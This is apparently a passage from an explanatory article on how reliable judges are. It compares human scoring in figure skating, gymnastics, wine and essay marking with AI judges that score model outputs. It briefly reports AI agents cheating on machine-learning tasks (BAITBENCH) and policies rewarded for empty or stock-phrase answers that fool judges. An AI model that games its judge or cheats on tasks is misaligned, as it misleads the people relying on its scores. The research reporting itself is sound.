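Unfortunately, institutions often have to decide in the middle. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of American medical research grants in which reviewers' scores could pick out the top 2% of applications but had almost no predictive value between there and the top 20%. The cutoff for funding usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%. (The authors note that fame may explain some of the agreement about the top 2%.)

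Dressage is the only one of the eight sports in which judges disagree more as the performance gets better. Heiniger and Mercier think the likeliest reason is that the judges have different ideas of what good dressage is. A gymnastics judge mostly subtracts points for faults, and a perfect routine has none, but elegance can't be scored by subtracting faults. The same may be true of conference papers, where a reviewer can be sure that a proof is wrong but has to guess whether a correct one matters. If so, scoring should get easier for an AI judge that checks for listed faults as the policy improves, but may get harder for one that judges overall quality.

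### How repeatability limits agreement

Two judges can't agree with each other reliably if neither can repeat their own scores. Suppose each score is a stable opinion plus independent noise that changes from day to day. Then:

correlation between judges = correlation between their stable opinions × √(repeatability of the first × repeatability of the second)

If both judges have a repeatability of 0.6 and their stable opinions correlate at 0.8, their scores will correlate at 0.48. Even if their stable opinions were identical, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.6. As this would predict, the pathologists agreed with each other less than they agreed with themselves.

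Judges can also be far below this ceiling. By Sunkavalli's figures for AI essay judges, one judge's repeated scores for essays on the same topic would correlate at 0.90, but two different judges' scores would correlate at only 0.72. Most of the disagreement between judges therefore came from stable preferences, compared with about half for the reviewers of the flawless grant proposal.

### What an AI judge can be expected to match

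Figures on human agreement can be used to estimate the highest score an AI judge could get on a test that uses human labels. An ideal judge would rank papers exactly as the average of an unlimited number of reviewers would. If single reviewers agree with each other on 61% of pairs, this judge would agree with any one of them on only about 70%, by the bell-curve calculation. A developer whose judge reaches 68% on such a test has very little left to gain, and one whose judge reaches 85% should look for a mistake in the test. Labels that average four reviewers would raise the limit to about 81%.

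The human figures are less useful as a standard for how much error to accept. Where two human reviewers often disagree, their level of agreement is a low standard, and AI judges may meet it without being right more often. *APRES* (2026) ran a version of the NeurIPS experiment with AI reviewers and found they could be significantly more consistent than the human committees. Agreement between different families of models varied more, however, and was sometimes worse than a random baseline.

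Errors can do more harm when they are consistent. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if some errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. A researcher whose good paper is rejected by chance at one conference can submit it to another with different reviewers. In training, the same judge usually scores the policy's answers at every step, so it can underrate the same kind of good answer every time.

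## What judging bodies changed and whether it worked

Judging bodies tend to reform after a scandal, and the scandals are usually about bias rather than noise. Figure skating is the best case because it has tried many remedies and published enough marks for outsiders to test whether some of them worked.

### The 2002 scandal and marks for each element

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian figure skating pair narrowly beat a Canadian pair for gold. Five judges had allegedly agreed to rank the Russians first in return for favours from the Russian judge in other events, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, and the International Olympic Committee investigated, found a French judge guilty of misconduct, and gave the Canadians gold medals as well.

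The scoring system had made such a deal easy. Each judge gave a skater two marks out of 6.0, and the majority of the panel decided the placings, so five judges on a panel of nine could settle the result.

The ISU replaced this system with separate marks for each part of a performance. Under the current rules on the ISU's website, a technical panel identifies every jump, spin and lift. Each of these elements has a fixed base value, so judges no longer decide how much a difficult jump is worth. Up to nine judges grade how well the skater performed each element, from −5 to +5, and mark the whole performance on broader qualities such as composition and skating skills, from 0.25 to 10.

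Splitting the score in this way reduces noise. *Home country preference analysis* (2018), the data notebook behind a BuzzFeed News investigation, covers 1,726 performances with 23,932 separately marked parts, or about 14 per performance. If a judge's errors on 14 equally weighted marks are independent, the average of those marks has about 27% as much error as a single mark.

But a judge who favours a skater can be a little generous on every part, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling. Judges in this data gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points, or about a quarter of a point per part, which is hard to spot in any single mark.

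### The random draw

The ISU also tried to make votes harder to sell by leaving it uncertain whether they would count. Sportcal reported that when a panel had 12 judges, a computer picked nine at random. The highest and lowest of their nine marks were then dropped, and the other seven formed the result.

The draw does not reduce bias on average. A biased judge among the 12 has a three in four chance of being picked and, if picked, makes up a ninth of the panel instead of a twelfth. Before any trimming, the judge's expected influence is 3/4 × 1/9, or 1/12, the same as if all 12 marks counted.

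Selecting judges at random adds noise. Suppose 12 judges' estimates of the gap between two skaters have a standard deviation of 3 points. Picking nine of those judges at random typically moves the average gap by about half a point. Skaters have lost places by less than that.

In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014) describes the result as the average of all 12 scores plus a random number. He adds that the statistician Jay Emerson found a case where the draw had changed who won a medal. The ISU then apparently scrambled the order of the marks on its score sheets, which made such cases harder to find. All nine judges on a panel now count towards the result.

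### What trimming does to one slanted judge

For each element and each broader quality, the ISU still drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. This trimmed mean is meant to limit the damage that one extreme mark can do. The table shows an example with nine marks, each out of 10.

| Case | The nine marks | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All judges are honest | 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
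| One judge gives 9.75 instead of 8.25 | 8.00, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00, 9.75 | 8.67 | 8.61 |
| One judge gives 9.00 instead of 8.25 | 8.00, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00, 9.00 | 8.58 | 8.61 |
| Two judges give 9.75 instead of 8.25 | 8.00, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00, 9.75, 9.75 | 8.83 | 8.82 |

In the second row, trimming removes the 9.75, but the skater still gains 0.11. The honest 9.00, which trimming would otherwise have removed, now counts, and the slanted judge's honest 8.25 has disappeared. The gain is the difference between those two marks divided by seven:

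gain = (9.00 − 8.25) ÷ 7 = 0.11

Trimming does limit how far one judge can move the result. A 10 would have had the same effect as a 9.75. But so would a 9.00, which matches another judge's honest mark and looks unremarkable. A slant that small has slightly more effect under trimming than under a plain average, because each remaining mark counts for a seventh of the result instead of a ninth.

A judge can also mark a rival down. If the rival has the same nine honest marks and the judge lowers an 8.75 to 7.25, the rival loses 0.11 for the same reason, and the gap between the two skaters becomes 0.21.

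Trimming gives almost no protection against two judges who push scores in the same direction. In the last row, it removes one of the two inflated marks but keeps the other, and the skater gains 0.32, three times as much as with one biased judge. Because a judge can achieve little alone, trimming gives judges a reason to trade votes, which is the problem the reforms were supposed to solve. AI judges that share a bias can distort the trimmed score in the same way, even though they have made no deal.

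### Hiding the judges' names

From 2002 the ISU published marks without revealing which judge had given them. It argued, as supporters of secret ballots do, that a national federation could not punish a judge whose marks it could not identify, and that a judge who had promised a vote could break the promise undetected.

Zitzewitz compared skaters' marks at events with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. Skaters with a compatriot on the panel received higher marks from that judge and from the other judges, who accounted for most of the benefit. He takes the other judges' higher marks as evidence of vote trading. For the 2002 Olympics, he had estimated the whole advantage at about two places in the final standings.

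After the ISU made marks anonymous, this combined bias grew by about 20%, but Science News reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The comparison was also between 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 and later events held under other rule changes, and most of the later events used an entirely new scoring system. The finding is therefore weak evidence that anonymity made bias worse, and it does not support the ISU's hope that anonymity would reduce bias.

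Anonymity made bias harder to study, since nobody outside the ISU could match a judge to a mark. A proposal from the United States, Greece and Russia to end anonymity won a majority of votes at one ISU congress but failed, according to Around the Rings' *ISU upholds election changes* (2021). In 2016 the national federations voted almost unanimously to name the judges again.

### What the named marks revealed

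Once judges' names were attached to their scores, home-country bias became simple to measure. The BuzzFeed News notebook takes each judge's total for a performance and subtracts the average total of the other judges. It then subtracts the judge's usual deviation, so that a judge who is generous to everyone doesn't look biased. On this measure, judges scored skaters from their own country 3.1 points above the rest of the panel and all other skaters 0.3 points below it, a difference of 3.4 points.

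The advantage appeared in every discipline. It ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 points in the free programs, which are longer and carry higher scores, and from 2.2 to 2.9 in the short programs. Among the seven countries with the most data, it ran from 2.4 points for Japanese judges to 4.6 for Chinese judges.

BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* tested each judge by shuffling the judge's deviations among the skaters a million times and counting how often this produced as large a preference for compatriots. For 27 of more than 200 judges, the odds were below 1 in 100,000. The ISU's member federations sent 16 of those 27 to the 2018 Olympics. Because the federations choose the judges, a judge who marks compatriots strictly may not be chosen again.

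If one judge on a panel of nine favors a skater by 3.4 points, the skater's score rises by about 0.4 points when the marks are averaged, and by up to 0.5 when the highest and lowest are dropped first. That can change the placings in a close contest. At Skate America in 2016, a Russian skater finished fourth, 0.20 points ahead of a Chinese skater. Replacing the Russian judge's marks with the average of the other judges' would have reversed their places.

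These figures measure disagreement with the panel but not its cause. A judge may prefer a style of skating common at home, or may know a compatriot's routine well enough to notice more in it. Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, looks for the cause in how judges and athletes are socialised in their own countries. If the bias is mostly a matter of taste, judges may not know they have it, and neither hiding nor publishing their names would reduce it much.

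The ISU had its own check, which flagged any mark too far from the panel's average. Former officials told BuzzFeed News that the permitted range, known as the corridor, was so wide that judges could easily stay inside it. When the reporters recreated the check from the ISU's public documents, it flagged barely 1% of the marks for technical elements and an even smaller share of those for artistic qualities.

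The corridor was too wide, but narrowing it would have flagged more honest disagreement along with more bias. The check also looked at one performance at a time, whereas home-country bias is a small effect repeated over many performances. Adding up a judge's deviations over a season works better, because random errors tend to cancel while the bias accumulates.

Comparing a judge's marks with the panel's also has a weakness, because an honest judge is the outlier when the others have colluded. One judge told BuzzFeed News about panels on which five or six judges had agreed beforehand how to mark a team.

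In 2018 the ISU set up independent panels to look for national bias at major competitions, according to AP's *ISU passes series of technical reforms for figure skating*. Judges still favoured their compatriots at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Lev Akabas of the sports business site Sportico found that judges gave skaters from their own country 1.93 points more than other judges did in the short programs and 3.34 more in the long ones. In the short programs, 30 of 36 judges favoured their compatriots. If each judge were equally likely to score compatriots higher or lower than other judges did, 30 or more would favour them about once in 29,000 tries.

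Both figures are a little lower than those from 2016 and 2017. But the newer figures come from one competition, and the ISU changed parts of the scoring in between, so it is hard to say whether naming the judges has reduced their bias.

### The 2026 ice dance final

The ice dance final at those Olympics was a public test of the trimmed mean. The French couple Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron won with 225.82 points, ahead of the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates with 224.39. One of the nine judges, who was French, gave the French couple 137.45 points in the free dance and the Americans 129.74, a gap of nearly eight points. Without that judge's scores, the Americans would have won gold, according to Newsday (2026).

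The free dance alone does not seem to explain this. If the French judge had scored the two couples equally instead of 7.71 points apart, the margin would have changed by at most 1.1 points (7.71 ÷ 7, since seven marks remain after trimming), less than the 1.43 by which the Americans lost. But the same judge had also clearly favoured the French couple in the rhythm dance, the first part of the event, which also counts towards the result.

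The French judge's total for the Americans was the lowest on the panel, and *Less human, more AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that it therefore did not count. This is a simplification, because the ISU trims each element separately, so the judge's low mark still counted wherever another judge gave a lower one. Even when trimmed, the French judge's mark affected the score by keeping the next-lowest mark in the average, as in the worked example.

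Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reported that the ISU declared "full confidence in the scores given". The ISU pointed to trimming, averaging and its committee for assessing officials. Judges normally differ, and these rules reduced the judge's influence on the result, but they could not bring it below a margin of 1.43 points.

There was a warning two months earlier at the Grand Prix Final, where the same judge put the Americans only narrowly ahead in the free dance even though the French couple had two deductions, one for a fall. A check across several competitions might have caught this before the Olympics.

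### Choosing judges by their record

Ski jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but the international federation chooses the panel for major events, and Zitzewitz found that it picks the least biased judges. The judges show less national bias in minor competitions, presumably to protect their chance of being picked for the Olympics. In figure skating, national federations picked the most biased judges, and bias was greater in minor competitions.

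When one ski jumping judge gives a compatriot a high mark, the other four also compensate by marking that jumper slightly lower, which leaves the jumper no better or worse off. The two sports differ in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that central selection is the cause. Still, it is the best evidence here that a reform can change how judges mark, rather than only limit or reveal what they do.

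At its congress in June 2026, the International Skating Union (ISU, 2026) announced a system for evaluating figure skating judges, developed with a company called Maelstrom. The system has assessed the accuracy, consistency and fairness of marks given by more than 500 judges at 84 competitions over three seasons. Starting in the 2026–27 season, the ISU will use the resulting rankings to appoint judges for the World Championships, and it plans to extend this to other major events later. The ISU has also appointed its first Head of Officials for figure skating, whose job includes evaluating judges and managing their performance.

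Such rankings could reward judges for guessing what the rest of the panel will do, because a judge who is right when the others are wrong looks inaccurate. Maelstrom seems aware of this. A forum user's notes on its presentation (cocteautwin, 2026, in *ISU Congress 2026*) describe a plan to have outside experts review cases where the outlier may be right. According to the same notes, about 15 to 20 of the 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics showed significant bias towards their own country.

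The ISU also plans to automate some of the measuring. It has spent two years testing cameras and AI software that track a skater's jump height, rotation and spin positions. Judges were to use these tools as support from the 2026–27 season, and the software might later contribute to the official score, according to the ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026). The software will be used first in singles skating. Cameras can show whether a skater completed a rotation, but human judges would still mark the composition of a dance, and their taste and loyalty would still affect those marks.

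### Rating judges in gymnastics and wine

Gymnastics had an earlier statistical system for rating judges. Mercier and Heiniger scaled judges' errors to the quality of the routine so that the international federation could give judges feedback, assign the best ones to the most important competitions and detect bias.

The same scaling makes national bias easier to detect. Suppose two judges each give compatriots an extra 0.1 points. The first judge's compatriots are excellent gymnasts, with a typical judging error of 0.1, and the second judge's are mediocre, with a typical error of 0.3. Dividing the extra points by the typical error gives a bias of 1.0 for the first judge and 0.33 for the second. Over 25 routines, luck alone would typically produce an average of about 0.2. The first result is five times that size and very unlikely to be luck, while the second could easily be.

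In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018), Heiniger and Mercier found that gymnastics judges as a group favour their compatriots. Individual judges differ widely, so it is worth choosing between them. In *International Bias Detected in Judging Gymnastic Competition* (1988), a study of the 1984 Olympics, Ansorge and Scheer found that judges also marked down gymnasts from countries in close competition with their own. A check only for favouritism towards compatriots would miss this second bias.

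To address noise in wine judging, *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014) proposes requiring judges to pass a test in which they unknowingly score the same wine more than once. The test sets how close the scores must be and accounts for the chance of passing by luck.

A judge can pass a short test by luck. One who chose at random between no award, bronze, silver and gold would give three identical glasses the same award one time in 16, or about 6%. About 10% of the judges in Hodgson's California tests were similarly consistent, so a single set of three glasses can't show which of them are skilled. With two sets, the chance of passing by luck falls to 1 in 256.

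When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to the results of a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had long experience in the wine industry. A competition that required judges to pass the test might struggle to fill its panels. Its scores would also still reflect any preference that consistent judges share, such as a taste for sweeter wines.

### Essay marking, by people and by machines

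Examining bodies need to catch unreliable markers early, because one marker may grade hundreds of essays in a week. Many have two people mark each essay independently and add a third if the marks are too far apart. If a single marker's reliability is 0.70, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.82 for the average of two markers, provided their errors are independent.

Another safeguard is to hide among the ordinary essays some that senior examiners have already marked. If a marker's scores for these differ too much from the agreed marks, the examining body can stop the marker and have the work marked again. Unlike the checks in skating, this one doesn't compare markers with each other, so it can catch an error they all share, unless the senior examiners share it too.

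Checking markers with hidden test essays is a slow way to catch rare errors. Suppose one essay in 20 is a hidden test, and a marker has a weakness that affects only one essay in 50. On average, the marker will grade 1,000 essays before reaching a hidden test that could reveal the weakness.

The testing industry also had to decide when a machine was good enough to score essays, years before language models could do it. The best-known criteria come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who worked at the testing company ETS, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They compare machine scores with human scores in several ways:

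| What the tester compares | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement between machine and human, by weighted kappa with squared weights | At least 0.70 |
| Correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Machine–human agreement compared with agreement between two humans | No more than 0.10 lower |
| Difference between the average machine score and the average human score | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
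| The same difference within a group of test takers, such as speakers of one language | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

A correlation of 0.70 means the machine's scores account for about half the variance in the human scores. The limit on how far the machine can fall below human agreement matters most when people agree well. If two human raters reach a weighted kappa of 0.85, the machine has to reach 0.75. If they reach only 0.72, that limit would allow 0.62, but the machine still has to reach 0.70.

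The last two thresholds are meant to catch bias. A machine can correlate well with human raters and still score everyone from one group a little too low. The limit is stricter for groups because differences in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average. However, a tester can only check groups that somebody has recorded.

Scoring programs that met criteria of this kind could still give high scores to nonsense. Many of the older programs relied on easily counted features, such as length, rare words, varied sentences and linking phrases. Good student writers tend to use more of these, so the programs agreed with human raters on ordinary essays. But a writer who knew what a program counted could produce long, grammatical, meaningless paragraphs full of rare words, and critics built software that generated such essays.

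The agreement figures did not reveal the problem because testers had calculated them from essays by students who were trying to make sense. None of those students were writing specifically to score well with the machine, whereas training always pushes a policy towards whatever the AI judge scores highly. Some testing organisations responded by having a human rater score each essay alongside the machine and by adding filters for unusual essays.

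### Noise, bias and exposure

| Reform | What it does | Evidence or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate marks for each element | Reduces noise | Home-country bias adds up across the marks |
| Double marking | Reduces noise | Raises reliability from 0.70 to 0.82 if errors are independent |
| Repeatability tests for wine judges | Would reduce noise | Few judges pass |
| Trimmed mean | Limits bias from one judge | Almost no protection against two |
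| Central selection of the least biased judges | Reduces bias | In ski jumping, a compatriot judge gives no net advantage |
| Limits on machine–human score differences | Reduce bias | Only for groups that the tester checks |
| Named marks | Expose bias | Judges still favoured compatriots at the 2026 Olympics |
| Corridor around the panel's average | Exposes extreme marks | Would have flagged barely 1% of element marks |
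| Statistical ratings of judges | Expose bias and noise | Reduce them only if they affect appointments |
| Hidden pre-marked essays | Expose a marker's errors | Reduce them only if someone stops the marker |
| Random draw | Adds noise | Leaves expected bias unchanged |
| Anonymity | Hides bias | Bias rose by about 20%, which may be chance |

Noise has been easier to reduce than bias, because adding more marks or more markers is enough. Reducing bias requires someone with the authority to replace a judge and a reason to do so. The ISU has been able to see which judges favour their compatriots since 2016, but it will first use these rankings to appoint judges for the 2027 World Championships.

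## How reliable AI judges are

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested many AI judges on fixed sets of answers from models that had not trained on the judges' scores. When scoring the same answer more than once, most judges were more consistent than human experts are. Their accuracy ranged from excellent to barely better than guessing, depending on the task and which model wrote the answers.

### Asking the same judge again

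*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges, the newest released in March 2026. For each verdict, a judge picked the better of two answers to a question. Some pairs came from MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers that human experts labelled with their preferences. Others came from *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake.

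Sixteen of the judges judged the same pairs several times. Their average test–retest reliability, where 1 means that a judge always agrees with itself, was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Judges were less consistent when the two answers swapped places, with the typical judge changing its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench, the harder set.

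Rewording the instructions can also change the scores. Sunkavalli had 11 judges score essays again with a paraphrased scoring guide and checked whether their order from strict to lenient changed. About 95% of pairs of judges kept the same order with the Portuguese guide, but only 78% did with the English one.

Switching to a new version of a model can change scores much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

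### Why temperature zero doesn't make a score right

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At 1, the model samples from these probabilities unchanged. At 0, it always takes the most likely piece, so the same prompt gives nearly the same verdict every time.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. Lowering the temperature made repeated scores of the same response more consistent. Their standard deviation was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. It did not make the average of the five scores more accurate, since the average had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true level at all three temperatures.

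Suppose a judge assigns a good answer a 40% probability of "accept" and a 60% probability of "reject". At temperature 1, it accepts the answer in about four calls out of ten, so the average over many calls is about 0.4, which at least reflects the judge's uncertainty. At temperature 0, it rejects the answer every time, so the verdict is perfectly repeatable but wrong.

Much of a judge's error remains even when random sampling is reduced. When Sunkavalli lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0, no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, while the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of responses the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98. Its agreement with a second judge was only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa.

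The small model Qwen 3 8B is an extreme case of a judge that is consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues measured its test–retest reliability at 0.99, yet it favored one of the two answer positions, choosing it 69% of the time, and its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29.

Asking a judge the same question twice at temperature 0 is a very weak test of its reliability. Zhu proposes rewording the prompt instead, which can expose instability even in a judge that always gives the same answer to identical prompts.

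### Mathematics, with and without an answer key

With an answer key, researchers can count how often a judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues did this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. An AI verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

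Youden's index is the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that does no better than chance scores 0. The rules score 0.90 here, and the AI verifier scores 0.50.

If only 50 answers out of 1,000 were correct, the AI verifier would accept 42 of them along with 319 wrong ones.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that open-source checkers often fail to recognize correct answers written in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with a small AI judge on 400 answers. The symbolic checker wrongly accepted none of them, while the AI judge gave credit for unfinished work. However, in about 8.7% of the responses it graded, the symbolic checker either rejected a correct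 answer or relied on a faulty key.

An AI judge can reject correct solutions more often than it accepts wrong ones. In *RIDE* (2025), GPT-5-mini graded solutions to 2,000 maths problems without seeing the answers. Of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions it accepted, 98% were correct, but it rejected 21% of that model's correct solutions, perhaps because some contained small slips on the way to the right answer. Its overall accuracy of 85.7% implies it accepted only about 3% of the wrong solutions.

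That low figure comes from a capable judge grading a much weaker model. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (2025) in which a judge without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. Stronger models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. A false positive rate measured on one model's answers therefore can't be applied to another model's answers, or to those of a policy that improves during training.

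Proofs are even harder to grade because they have no final number to check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites the QEDBench benchmark, where AI judges sometimes gave near-perfect scores to false derivations.

### Rubric criteria

In medicine and science, the judge usually checks an answer against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which a weak judge marked 10.3% of unmet medical criteria as met and 6.8% of met ones as unmet. For science criteria, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. The reference verdicts came from a panel of leading AI models, so these rates measure how often the weak judge disagreed with better judges, not how often doctors or scientists would have disagreed with it.

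A judge's errors add up over a rubric. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all seven verdicts right only about 54% of the time for a medical answer that meets four of seven criteria.

| Checker and task | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Youden's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini, maths without answers | about 3% | 20.8% | 0.76 |
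| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the criteria that judges find hardest. The researchers started with instructions that had several requirements, such as a format, a tone and points to include. Four AI judges checked every criterion, and the researchers removed those on which all four agreed. They then asked the same judges about each remaining criterion separately. Where the four still disagreed, the researchers used the label given by two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and dropped the case if those two differed. This left 1,452 hard cases.

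On the hard test, the balanced accuracy of twelve judges ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge gets right, so guessing would give 50%. The equivalent range on Youden's index is 0.11 to 0.70.

The top of that range is hard to interpret because o3 helped set the labels. Human annotators checked a sample of 160 labels from the whole benchmark and agreed with 85% of them. On disputed cases that people had labelled, o3 was right 79.9% of the time. The bottom of the range isn't typical of everyday use, because the researchers removed the easy criteria. GPT-4o scored 84% on an easier set of disputed cases and 56% on the hard set.

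How a developer prompts the judge can matter as much as which judge they choose. On a mix of easy and hard cases, GPT-4.1 scored 63% when it checked all the criteria in one call without reasoning, and 82% when it checked one criterion per call and reasoned before each verdict. The second method costs more, since a rubric with seven criteria needs seven calls instead of one.

### Essays

Essays allow the most direct comparison between AI judges and people, because two trained raters marked each of the American school essays that Sunkavalli used. The table shows four sets of essays, each scored on its own scale. The typical error is the root mean square difference from a human rater's score. The last two columns show differences in average strictness, as a share of each set's scale.

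| Essay set | Best AI judge's typical error | Other human rater's typical error | Strictest vs most lenient AI judge | Human rater vs human rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 | 23% | 1.0% |

The best judge did better than the second human rater on one set and worse on the other three. The best judges come closer to the human raters at ranking essays. Their scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with one human rater's, while the other human's correlated at 0.62 to 0.77.

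AI judges are least reliable in how strictly they score. Strictness cancels out when one judge scores every answer in a GRPO group, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. On the first set of essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, a typical AI judge failed an essay that a human rater had passed in 66% of all cases, compared with 4% for the other human rater.

None of the 12 judges would have met the testing industry's criteria for machine scoring on the Brazilian practice essays. Their correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, below the usual minimum of 0.70, and only one had an average score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The human scores may explain part of the shortfall, because they came from practice websites that don't record who marked each essay. Correcting each judge's strictness with 100 human-marked essays reduced the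 typical error only from 191 points to 160, so most of the error had other causes.

### Biases

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by how far each judge strayed from choosing the first answer half the time. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.5 for the median judge and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4 was still off by 8.3 points. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels a constant preference for one position, but doubles the number of judge calls.

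AI judges in 2023 clearly preferred longer answers. In the newer test by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt and caution that other rubrics might bring the bias back.

A rater who likes an essay overall may also mark its grammar and structure too generously, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli found that, on the two essay sets where AI judges and human raters could be compared directly, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

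**Surface signals.** Some judges accept a response that contains no answer, only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that sounds like the start of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which, on average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of such responses, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, and larger judges were not consistently better at rejecting such responses. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal this weakness, because few models produce these responses unless training has rewarded them.

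**A model's own answers.** *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and found that those better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

A judge can be less accurate on its own answers even without favouritism. In JudgeBench, one model writes both answers in a pair, so a judge can't favour its own answer over another model's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 64.3% of pairs written by GPT-4o but in only 44.8% of pairs it wrote itself. The other four judges also did worse on Claude's pairs, but by at most seven points. The most likely explanation is that when a model makes a mistake in an answer, it tends to miss that mistake when grading.

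AI judges aren't always more lenient towards models from their own family. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether AI agents had cheated on machine learning tasks. Neither was significantly more lenient towards its own family, and the two agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. The judges had unusually good evidence, including each solution's score on hidden test data. Kappa fell to 0.52 on the one type of task where they had to distinguish agents that cheated from agents that looked at the test labels but didn't use them in the final solution.

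### Grading a question the judge can't answer

Tan and colleagues tested whether recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one by having models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs. Overall, the two accuracies were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Judging was easier in maths, where GPT-4o solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. It was harder in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but picked the correct program in only 64% of pairs.

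*Variation in Verification* offers the explanation that a judge without an answer key tends to work out its own solution and compare. If that solution is wrong, the judge rejects a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite figures in which a judge rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. A judge that works this way would also accept a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, which fits what Lu and colleagues found within model families.

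The best AI judges become more accurate as models improve. The best judge that Tan and colleagues tested, o3-mini, scored 80.9% on JudgeBench. In Norman and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, though their scoring is more lenient and raises GPT-4o's score from 56.6% to 66.7%. But the policy being trained usually improves too, and JudgeBench pairs contain mistakes by GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

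### What agreement with people can hide

AI judges are clearly better than people at repeating their own verdicts. Pathologists who saw the same biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis 35% to 83% of the time, depending on the diagnostic class. Matching people's verdicts is less useful, because people can make the same mistakes as the judge.

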